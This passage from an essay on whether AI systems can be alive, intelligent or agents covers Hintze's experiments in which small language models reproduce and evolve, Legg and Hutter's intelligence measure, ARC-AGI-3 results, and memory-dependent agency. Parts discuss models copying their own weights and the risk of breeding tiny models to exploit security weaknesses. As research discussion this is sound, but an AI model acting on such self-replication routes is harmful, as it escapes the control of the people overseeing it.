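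He does make the first clause measurable. Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, developed statistics that work for programs and fossils alike. The idea is that selection tends to keep what is useful, so persistence is evidence of adaptation. Give every component of the system, such as a genotype or a family of fossil animals, a counter *a* that goes up for as long as the component lasts. If *D* components are present at time *t*, the mean cumulative activity is

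*Ā*(*t*) = (1/*D*) Σ *a*ᵢ(*t*)

For instance, three families that have lasted 10, 20 and 60 million years have a mean age of 30 million years. Some things last by luck, so the researchers also run a "shadow" version of a model, with random selection, and look for activity beyond the shadow's.

*Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) uses these statistics to sort systems by whether their adaptive activity is absent, bounded or growing without bound. Adaptive activity keeps growing in the fossil record but not in Echo, a well-known computer model of an ecology. The comparison is somewhat loose, because a researcher has to decide what counts as a component, and a family of trilobites is very different from a string of computer code. But it shows that a system can meet all three Darwinian requirements and still lack the continued growth in adaptive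 activity that made evolution on Earth remarkable.

Bedau sees no reason in principle why a computer could not show supple adaptation, since it is a process that depends on how the parts interact, whatever they are made of. On his view, a computer "simulation" of life could therefore be literally alive. Supple adaptation also comes in degrees, so a population of programs could be slightly alive.

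### Breeding language models

Researchers have been combining artificial life and language models for some time. *From Text to Life* (2024) notes that both process information and produce complex sequences of patterns, but these abilities fall far short of reproduction. Hintze asks whether a language model could itself meet the three Darwinian requirements. His single-author manuscript has been submitted to the journal *Artificial Life* but has not yet been peer reviewed. A language model wrote the code and ran the experiments, and Hintze says he checked its work.

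The obvious way for a model to reproduce is to copy the file that contains its weights, which other researchers have already shown to be possible. But a computer copies files exactly, so the copies would all be the same. Without differences between the copies, selection cannot occur, so a model that spreads this way reproduces without evolving.

Hintze therefore tried a less exact method on tiny models, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights. The model produces a text that contains the instructions for making its offspring and is also the offspring's training data. The mathematician John von Neumann had proposed the same double use of a description for self-reproducing machines. Because a language model's output is partly random, the text sometimes contains errors, which are the mutations. Most were fatal, but the offspring inherited the harmless ones.

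To see whether selection could improve such a model, Hintze deliberately began with a poor one, which copied itself exactly only 5.5% of the time. Every model received the same amount of computation and used what was left after its own training to produce offspring. Each new generation consisted of 100 models drawn at random from all the offspring. After 16 generations, the models copied themselves exactly 92% of the time. Two mutations that spread through the whole population explain the change. Accurate copiers left more working offspring, so selection favored them even though nobody scored the models for accuracy.

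This is evolution, but the models had become better only at copying. It also happened in a single population, which nearly failed at the start, when only 7 to 12 of the 100 models could reproduce. In an earlier trial, Hintze had chosen parents by how fast they reproduced. In generation 17, a mutant that hardly trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

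Another lineage did learn a task, which was to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones and required memory. It began at about the level of chance and after 107 steps handled all 80 test cases correctly. But the same search without any language model made progress about as quickly, so the language model doesn't seem to have helped. Whatever had no effect on reproduction decayed. In a lineage that carried 100 facts of this kind, mutations damaged 26 of them within 300 steps, and the model could then answer only 84 of the 100 questions.

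Hintze also tried passing on the weights directly, with random mutations. He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. He gave them the block task too, and their average score rose from 50% to no more than 60%. At the highest rate, most populations died out because harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection could remove them. Twelve others each evolved a change that switched off their own mutation, so they made perfect copies from then on and stopped evolving. When Hintze prevented exact copies from reproducing, all 80 populations he tested died out.

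Most mutations do harm, so selection favours parents that make fewer of them. Programs, unlike living things, can reduce the number to zero. Evolution in a population of self-copying models may therefore tend to stop, as it did in the frozen populations.

### How much a larger model passes on

These experiments used models that know almost nothing. For a more realistic test, Hintze took a published model with 0.6 billion weights, which is still very small by current standards, and trained a new model of the same design on text that the first one had produced. He then measured what the child had recovered of its parent's ability:

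recovery = (child's score − chance) / (parent's score − chance)

Hintze found that, across seven standard tests, a child recovered roughly a third of its parent's margin over guessing after about two days of computing on one powerful chip. For example, if guessing gives 25% and the parent scores 55%, a child that recovers a third of the margin scores 35%. The child copied the short text needed for reproduction far better than it copied its parent's knowledge. More training might narrow the gap, but it is unclear how far, because his data fit both a curve that levels off at about 41% and a straight line that keeps rising.

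He measured only one generation of this larger model. He expects each further generation to lose more, as other researchers have found when repeatedly training models on the output of earlier ones. He estimates that producing a population of 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on a single consumer graphics card. The parent was too small to write its own reproductive text, so he had to train it to do so. The smallest model that wrote a working one was 45 times larger, and copying a model of that size by teaching is not affordable at present.

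On this evidence, tiny language models can evolve, while capable ones can copy themselves exactly but can't yet evolve in any practical way. Hintze concludes that a language model can meet the Darwinian definition if the word "chemical" is dropped. This conclusion seems right for the three requirements, if the results are correct.

### Whether a language model could be alive

De Collibus (2023), in *Are Large Language Models "alive"?*, argues that no large language model is alive. His main point is that life and intelligence are separate. A house dust mite is alive although it can't hold a conversation. Living things evolved intelligence as a tool for staying alive, and nobody has shown that intelligence can give rise to life. A model's fluency is therefore not evidence of whether it is alive. Hintze accepts this, and anyone who uses a Darwinian definition probably has to, since none of the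 three requirements involves intelligence.

De Collibus also observes that people can switch a model off and restart it without it ever being alive or dead. This argument is weaker because dormant spores and frozen sperm also stop and start again, and Bedau treats them as borderline cases that return to life when conditions are suitable.

De Collibus lastly argues that it makes no sense to ask whether an AI system is alive until artificial life has caught up with biology, because researchers still struggle to simulate a nematode worm. Hintze replies that the definition doesn't require complexity, and that viruses are far simpler than worms. This is a good reply, but it relies on counting viruses as alive.

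The same assumption matters when critics object that a program depends on a machine it didn't make. Hintze answers that no organism makes everything it needs. People need certain amino acids from their food, and a virus needs a host that supplies its entire metabolism. Anyone who accepts viruses as living can't reject programs merely for having a host. Joyce, however, does not accept a virus alone as living, and he asks where the information that makes the evolution possible is held. In Hintze's experiments, some of it is in the surrounding software, which runs the models' instructions and samples their output. This software does not evolve along with the models, so it looks much like the borrowed enzymes in the test tube. Hintze compares it to physics and chemistry, which apply equally to every organism, but the software, unlike the laws of physics, was written for the experiment. Tierra's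 programs do better on this test because they contain their own copying routine, though they still depend on a processor and a language that Ray made for them.

So whether Hintze's tiny models are alive depends on how strictly one reads "self-sustaining". The Darwinian definition excludes the chatbots that people use every day on any reading, because they don't reproduce with inherited variation. Human culture adapts supplely and produced these chatbots, but that doesn't make them alive under Bedau's second clause, since culture also produced cars, which he means to exclude.

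Bedau and Joyce could disagree about whether a future system is alive. Hintze describes one possibility that he did not test, in which a model copies its weights and then trains the copy further, so each generation inherits what earlier ones learned. He calls this Lamarckian, after the biologist who thought animals inherit acquired traits, and does not count it as life under Joyce's Darwinian definition. Bedau would count it as life if it kept producing new solutions, since he does not require the mechanism to be Darwinian.

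Whether a program evolves is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Avida's populations meet all three Darwinian requirements and are harmless. Computer worms have done a great deal of damage although, as Ray noted, they reproduce without evolving. A capable model that copied itself exactly onto other people's machines would also fail the definition, however many copies it made. Evolution adds the risk that a program's descendants may do things that nobody designed or expected. Hintze thinks the most immediate danger of that kind comes from very small models, because they are cheap enough for someone to breed one to exploit a security weakness.

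## Measuring intelligence by success in new environments, from Legg and Hutter to ARC-AGI

Hintze's language models evolved, but they became better only at copying themselves. Researchers who want to measure machine intelligence usually test how well a system does in situations that are new to it, without asking whether it is alive or how it came about.

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, turned this idea into an equation. They began with psychologists' definitions of human intelligence, such as the "ability to adapt oneself adequately to relatively new situations in life". In each definition, an agent deals with an environment, can succeed or fail at some goal, and cannot know everything about the environment in advance. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". By "agent"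 they mean anything that receives signals and responds with actions, which is much looser than Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions.

### The formula

In this set-up, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the possible signals are cold with a reward of 0, warm with 1, hot with 0.3 and roasting with 0. Ashby's kitten by the fire is in much the same position. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because many agents have no language and people already train animals this way. An environment can give rewards for winning a game or solving a puzzle, so the same kind of signal can represent very different goals.

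The intelligence of an agent is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ)

- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.
- π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer program can describe, which is infinitely many.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter cap it at 1.
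- *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

The weights differ because infinitely many equal positive weights would not have a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, and they defend this with a typical intelligence-test question that asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. People who set such tests mark 10 as correct because they prefer the simpler rule, and agents that do the same score higher under Legg and Hutter's weights.

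A toy example with three environments, A, B and C, shows how the sum works. If their complexities are 2, 3 and 5, their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in A and nothing elsewhere scores 0.25. A generalist that earns 0.5 in all three scores half the sum of the weights, or about 0.20. The specialist scores higher because A has more than half of the total weight.

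Specialists usually do badly when there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It played chess superbly, but chess is a fairly complex environment and so has little weight, and Deep Blue could do nothing in the others. A very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards would score higher than one that acts at random, because almost every environment has some regularity to learn.

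AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed earlier, gets the highest score. It considers every environment that could explain what it has seen, gives simpler ones more weight and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer can run AIXI. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly either, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a given task. Legg and Hutter suggest that a practical test could use a measure of complexity that can be calculated, based partly on how long a program takes to run.

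An agent can earn reward by learning, by responding flexibly or because someone built the right answers into it, and the formula counts the reward the same way in each case. The goals always come from outside the agent, so a bacterium's need for food affects its score only if an environment rewards eating. Di Paolo's approach is almost the opposite, because the standard has to be the organism's own. Legg and Hutter considered putting the rewards inside the agent, but a perfect agent with full control of its own rewards would give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to people taking drugs.

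### The choice of reference computer

The length of a program depends on the language in which someone writes it. In a language that has a single command for "play chess", the chess environment is very simple. Suppose that a second reference computer gives A, B and C the complexities 4, 2 and 3. The agents behave exactly as before, but the order reverses:

| Reference computer | Complexities of A, B, C | Weights | Specialist | Generalist |
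|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 3, 5 | 1/4, 1/8, 1/32 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Second | 4, 2, 3 | 1/16, 1/4, 1/8 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

Legg and Hutter knew about this weakness. They point out that the choice of computer has a limited effect, because a program for one computer will run on another if a translator is added to it. Switching computers can therefore change a complexity by at most the length of the translator. But the weights are powers of two, so even a 20-bit translator, shorter than three typed characters, allows a weight to change by a factor of about a million.

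Nine years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how serious the problem is. Leike and Hutter take any program, such as one that does nothing, and describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing but permanently stops giving reward once the agent does anything else. Some reference computers give this environment nearly all of the weight, so doing nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. Similarly, if the dominant environment withholds all reward from any agent whose first action is the one AIXI would take, AIXI scores close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

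Leike and Hutter agree that the computers in their examples are unnatural, but they could not find a satisfactory account of what makes a computer natural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank computers by how easily they imitate one another, and proved that the method yields no ranking. One could also require a short translator to some standard computer, but then somebody has to choose the standard. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the longer version of their paper, Legg and Hutter report that natural choices of reference computer had little effect on the order of the simple agents they compared. In practice, sensible people would probably choose similar computers and get similar results for very capable agents, but a person still chooses the computer, much as Ashby chose the 45-degree mark on his homeostat.

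The preference for simple environments also has a drawback, whichever computer one chooses. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the score depends almost entirely on those below it. A single environment of 100 bits has a weight of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, which seems far too short for a program that describes a power grid. A system's skill at running a power grid, or at attacking one, would therefore hardly affect its score, so Υ would be a poor measure of danger even if someone could calculate it.

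### Adapting with too little knowledge

By the computer scientist Pei Wang's definition, which Chen quotes, an information-processing system is intelligent to the extent that it can adapt to its environment despite having too little knowledge and too few resources. Adapting here includes changing the environment to suit the system, and it refers more to the system's effort than to its success. A doctor who makes the best use of poor information but gets the diagnosis wrong has therefore still acted intelligently.

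Wang's definition differs most clearly from Legg and Hutter's over AIXI, the agent at the top of their scale. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so on a strict reading of Wang's definition it is not intelligent at all. Requiring a system to work with limited resources seems right for real machines and animals, none of which has time to consider everything. But Wang's definition doesn't provide a numerical score, and effort is much harder to measure than reward. Still, in a 2018 survey of researchers and engineers by Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis, 56% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed with it, more than with any of the other eight definitions.

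### Why skill is not intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to measuring a system's success without also asking how it acquired the skill. When a person plays chess very well, we can safely infer that she is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and she must have used more general abilities to learn it. The same inference fails for machines because their builders can, as Chollet puts it, "buy" skill in two ways.

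Developers can put their own knowledge into a program. If an engineer works out how to solve one kind of IQ test question and codes the solution, the program will do well on those questions, but the intelligence is the engineer's. Chollet considers the program no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

They can also use a huge amount of training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores every situation it has seen together with a good response to it. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and repeats that response. With enough examples, this program could master any video game, although it could not handle anything beyond small variations on what it has stored. He thought the deep-learning systems of 2019 were not very different. OpenAI Five had trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game *Dota 2* and beat top human players.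 Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

So Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. The one-sentence version of his definition, which *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes, has four further terms:

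- The scope is the range of tasks in which someone is interested.
- Priors are what the system knows before it starts.
- Experience is what it goes through while acquiring the skill.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the tasks differ from anything the system or its developers have prepared for.

If two programs know equally little about a new card game and reach the same level of skill, one after 20 games and the other after two million, the first is more intelligent. Avida's populations, which tested millions of genomes, would do badly by this measure.

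Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet doesn't think intelligence can be universal. People are good at finding the shortest route through a set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited point. They can hardly handle four-dimensional shapes. Chollet concludes that human intelligence is broad but specialised, and that a test for human-like intelligence should use tasks that suit people. Choosing those tasks is as much a human decision as choosing the reference computer for Legg and Hutter's measure, but Chollet makes it openly.

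### From puzzles to games

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One pair might show a hollow blue square, then the same square filled in red. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or specialised knowledge, only basic ideas that people acquire early in life, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Since every puzzle has its own rule, memorising earlier puzzles should help very little.

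The proportion of ARC-AGI puzzles that a system solves does not measure how efficiently it solves them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. A player gets no instructions and has to work out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, says in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the games are meant to test exploring, building a model of how the game works, choosing a goal, and planning how to reach it while correcting mistakes.

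The new score also measures efficiency by comparing the number of actions a system needs with the number people need. Counting actions is a reasonable way to measure what Chollet calls experience, because every action gives the player new information about the game. To set the human standard, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level. This standard is fairly demanding because it leaves out everyone who failed the level. ARC Prize says people can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score only 48% on the public ones.

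### The scores in 2026

At the launch in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. In September, ARC Prize published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The same model got both scores on the same hidden set of games, but with different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. ARC Prize's standard harness is deliberately simple and the same for every company's models. It lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes between moves. The other harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise a long game instead of dropping its beginning.

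OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Under that harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after each action, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the model also lost its oldest moves. When OpenAI turned on two memory features, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

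Those results also suggest that memory mattered more than how long the model reasoned. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and with OpenAI's memory features it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level. At the highest level, switching from the standard harness to OpenAI's raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6%.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol had used the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement in a short time.

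Another very high score followed Astra's release. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5 in the company's own harness, against 30.16% without it. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and it can be compared with ARC Prize's figures only if the games were the same. If the claim is right, a good harness can make up for a large difference between models.

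### Which system took the test

*Physarum* had a similar problem. When Reid and colleagues made its slime trail useless, far fewer cells got around the barrier. Removing a memory that a system normally uses does not reveal the system's true ability, because without that memory it is a different system. A human player also remembers what she was thinking a move ago, and nobody would test her without that memory.

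ARC Prize uses the standard harness because it wants to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and because it expects a future AGI to manage with a plain interface by deciding for itself what to write down. That is sensible for comparing models, but the result with OpenAI's memory features is more relevant to judging what a model can do in ordinary use, since people use the model with such features.

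A third harness, PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run its own programs. In the maze game, Astra first wrote a program for finding its way, then added others for fighting guards, predicting the patrols, and checking its predictions against what happened. The people ARC Prize tested had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

The scores are evidence of flexible response rather than learning, if learning means a lasting change in the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize on how efficiently the model "learns" to solve new environments. But the model's weights presumably stayed fixed, and what it found out about a game was in its notes and retained reasoning. Without those, it would have to start the same game from scratch, much as the homeostat did when an old environment returned.

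### What a score of 99.9% proves

By ARC Prize's measure, Astra is now more efficient than people at these games. With OpenAI's memory features and at the highest effort level, it used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model worked out the rules of a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could solve the games.

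Efficiency can be measured in money as well as in actions. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts.

More important for Chollet's definition, the score counts only the experience that a system gains during the game, while the definition also takes into account what the system brought with it. A large language model has been trained on far more text than any person has read, and a company could generate thousands of similar games to train it on. Keeping the test games secret prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but doesn't rule out that kind of training. ARC Prize does not report how much similar material Astra was trained on. There is therefore good evidence that Astra is efficient within the games, but its intelligence in Chollet's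 full sense is still uncertain.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different doubt, that the test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. ARC Prize largely accepts this limitation. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It said at the launch that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system has this ability. It writes of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of what people deal with.

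ARC Prize announced the limitation before anyone came close to a perfect score, so it is not entirely fair to suspect it of changing its standard once systems could meet it, as critics may, particularly now that it is planning a harder test. But a definition that covers every human skill is very hard to test with games. A low score could show that a system lacked something people have, but a high score doesn't show how far the system's ability extends. Since Astra's result, ARC-AGI-3 can no longer reveal much about what the best systems lack.

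### Prediction instead of adaptation

Chen takes a wider view and judges six definitions of intelligence by Carnap's four tests. There is no numbered ranking, but each definition gets some credit and at least one serious objection:

| Definition | In its favour | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| What IQ tests measure | Exact, and useful for people | Leaves out infants and animals, and AI can specialise in the tests |
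| Solving complex problems | Simple, and close to how AI researchers measure progress | "Complex" means different things for different solvers |
| Maximising reward | Simple | Favours short-sighted greed, and nobody can compare a person's inner rewards with a machine's |
| Adapting to the environment | Simple, and widely accepted by experts | Admits bacteria and viruses, and says little about planning |
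| Learning efficiently | Draws attention to how a system learns, not only to results | Children often learn faster than adults, so intelligence would fall with age |
| Predicting | Simple and easy to test | Admits weather-forecasting programs, and leaves out action |

Chen partly misreads Chollet on learning efficiency. Chen takes Chollet's definition to assume that every system has unlimited data, but Chollet treats unlimited data as a way to fake intelligence. Chen's objection about children doesn't depend on this mistake. A defender could answer that adults seem less intelligent than children only if one ignores that adults learn much harder tasks.

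Chen prefers prediction to adaptation because we judge adaptation by how well a system copes with its current environment, which gives too little credit for preparing for one it may face later. Adaptation can also happen without much thought, as when birds migrate partly by instinct, so Chen regards it as a result of intelligence rather than intelligence itself. Prediction helps to explain how intelligent behaviour comes about, because a system that can foresee the results of its actions can choose among them. Predictions are also easy to check.

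The point about planning is persuasive, but Chen's examples of adaptation mix several senses of the word. Tardigrades are tiny animals that survive freezing, but Di Paolo explicitly does not count such toughness as adaptivity. Viruses that can infect several species evolved that ability. The jumping spider changes how it hunts to suit its prey, a flexible response that some people would call a little intelligent. These cases show that "adapting" is too broad without further explanation, but they are a much weaker objection to Wang's definition, which requires a system to process information and make do with too little of it.

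Chen, too, considers prediction alone insufficient, and defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from the prediction. If two people foresee rain and only one takes an umbrella, only that person benefits from the prediction. To test a laundry robot, one would ask it when to hang out the washing and then check how wet the clothes were at the end.

But dry clothes benefit the robot's owner. If a benefit to the owner is enough, many existing machines should count as intelligent, yet Chen denies that current commercial AI agents are intelligent, partly because they do not seek any benefit of their own. If the benefit has to matter to the robot itself, the wetness of the clothes is the wrong measure. Chen also says that present AI systems cannot keep updating their predictions as new information arrives. Astra's maze games make that claim hard to defend, because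 the model revised its account of the rules and checked its predictions as it played.

How dangerous a system is depends little on who benefits from its predictions. A weather-forecasting program predicts well but takes no action, whereas a system that predicts how people or computers will react, and acts on those predictions, can do great harm on its owner's behalf. ARC-AGI-3 tests prediction and action together, but only in closed games where a wrong move hurts nobody. A high score is some evidence that a system could find its way around an unfamiliar computer network, but the test doesn't measure whether the system would obey an instruction to stay out.

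## Large language models whose weights do not change in use

When GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game, it kept its findings in its notes, while its weights presumably stayed the same. Most large language models in use work this way. Whether such a system adapts therefore depends on whether it includes only the weights or also the conversation, the software around the model, or even the company that trains the next version. Philosophers disagree about whether language models are agents partly because they draw this boundary differently.

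### What changes and what stays fixed

A language model takes in a text and gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability:

*p*(next token | text so far; *W*)

*W* stands for the weights, usually billions of numbers. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

Training sets a model's weights, which start as random numbers, as Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) explain in *Transforming Agency*. Given "Elephants don't play", an untrained model might give the highest probability to "purple" when the next word in the training text is "chess". The training program measures the error, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce it, and makes those changes. A common measure of the error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct word. The error is 4.6 if the model gave "chess" a probability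 of 1%, and 0.1 if it gave 90%. Training GPT-3, a model from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Developers then usually train the model further, for instance to give answers that people rate highly.

Once the model is in use, its behaviour can still change in three ways:

- In-context learning: a user explains three invented words, and the model translates a sentence that contains them. The text has changed but *W* has not, and a new conversation starts without the three words.
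- External memory: the harness saves notes in a file and adds the relevant ones to later texts.
- Retraining: the company trains a new set of weights, perhaps partly on past conversations, and releases it as a new version.

Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

Fixed weights alone do not rule out learning. *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) describes a simulated robot, by Eduardo Izquierdo and Inman Harvey, that learned even though the connections in its neural network were fixed. The robot had to find food that lay either up or down a temperature gradient. It learned which direction led to food, and when conditions changed it learned the opposite. It seems to have kept track of its situation in the activity of one slowly changing neuron. So anyone who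 says that a language model can't learn because its weights are fixed also has to explain why a record held outside the weights doesn't count.

### Four places to draw the boundary

Suppose an accountant is using a language model to prepare a client's accounts. The model assumes that the client's financial year ends in December, and she tells it that the year ends in March.

If the system is the weights alone, her correction does not change it, and it does not adapt in any of the four senses. Training fitted the weights to their task, but they do not keep adjusting afterwards. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* recommends calling a network trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward) a "policy" rather than an "agent", because people who call it an agent assume what researchers still have to show. That recommendation seems right for a file of weights.

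Within the same conversation, the model uses March for the rest of the morning. This is a flexible response by the model, which has not changed. If the system is the whole conversation, however, the correction is a change that lasts as long as the system does, and one could reasonably call it learning. People who disagree about whether in-context learning counts as learning may therefore be talking about different systems. The conversation also includes the accountant, who noticed the mistake. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that a person in the loop makes the combined system much more tolerant of errors. An agent that works alone and gets each step right 98% of the time has about a 36% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake, if the errors are independent and it can't correct them.

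The third possibility is an agent with a harness and stored memory. The harness saves the correction, and next month the agent uses March without being told, which is learning in the ordinary sense. A well-known example is Smallville, a virtual town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 for 25 characters run by a language model. The software stored each character's observations, scored them for importance and gave the model the relevant ones whenever the character had to act. From time to time, it also prompted the model to draw more general conclusions from recent memories, and stored those. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited the others and organised it.

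Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, conclude that language models are not yet agents but that an architecture like Smallville's, with more modules, might be. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, are more doubtful, arguing that memory and tools do not turn language model agents into normal agents because they inherit the models' problems, such as made-up facts and unpredictable behaviour. One difficulty is deciding what makes it the same agent from one month to the next. The accountant could keep the stored notes and switch to another company's model, or keep the model and delete the notes. Either change could greatly alter the agent's behaviour, and it is unclear which one would replace it with a different agent.

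Finally, the system might be the model together with the company that retrains it. Here the weights do change, and there is also something like regulation, because a company that runs out of money closes, and its managers cut spending to prevent that. The biologist Francisco Varela's general definition of autonomy even extends to social systems, as Froese and Ziemke note, although he objected to calling institutions autopoietic. But these viability limits belong to the company rather than the model, since the company might withdraw a model to stay in business.

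| What counts as the system | What changes in use | Senses of adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | Nothing | None |
| One conversation | The text | Flexible response, or learning that lasts until the conversation ends |
| Agent with harness and memory | The text and the stored notes | Flexible response and learning |
| Model with its company | All of these, and the weights at each retraining | Flexible response, learning, and regulation of the company's finances |

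### Models that update their own weights

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a model that helps change its own weights. The model read a passage and wrote its own training material, such as a list of the passage's implications. It then trained on that material and answered questions without seeing the passage again. The researchers rewarded it for writing material that improved its answers. Its accuracy rose to 47%, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone, and was slightly higher than when it trained on material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But as it learned more passages, it did worse on the earlier ones, a weakness it shares with Ashby's homeostat.

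*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), by Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues, describes a model that keeps training while it works on a single hard problem. The model improved on the best known result for a math problem posed by Paul Erdős and wrote programs for graphics chips that ran up to twice as fast as the best earlier ones. It trained only for the problem at hand, so this is closer to intense practice for one task than to lifelong learning.

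With methods like these, the model itself can learn through changes to its weights, without notes in a harness. The goals still come from outside, because the researchers decided which questions counted and what earned a reward. The argument that language models lack agency because their weights are fixed therefore does not apply to these systems, but the argument that they lack it because their goals come from outside still does.

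### Barandiaran and Almendros on three conditions

Some definitions of agency are easy to meet. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, define it as the capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents, which a language model has once a harness lets it send emails. Barandiaran and Almendros require more. They apply the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran had developed with Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde for cases such as the bacterium, and conclude that a language model is not an autonomous agent:

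- Individuality fails because the model is not a product of its own activity, and that activity does not even directly affect it.
- Normativity fails because the model does not generate its own norms or goals.
- Interactional asymmetry fails in part, because the model is not the origin and sustained source of its interaction with the environment.

They call the model an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks".

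Whether the third condition is met depends most on what counts as part of the system. A chatbot on its own runs only when prompted, while a harness can run a model in a loop for days after a single instruction. A person still starts the loop, so the condition may not be fully met, but much of what happens afterwards comes from the agent.

The first condition is also less clear than it looks. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves describe Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, then trains on the results. A model trained this way is partly a product of its own activity, and so is one that writes its own training material. A defender can reply that a cell has to keep remaking itself to exist at all, whereas the company could stop training the model at any point without losing anything it already had. That difference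 is real, but a system's activity can affect it even if it doesn't have to maintain itself.

The denial rests mainly on the remaining requirement, normativity. Adding memory or tools, or letting the model update its weights, does not give it a goal of its own. The argument therefore convinces only someone who already thinks an agent needs goals it sets itself.

### Butlin on usefulness for a goal

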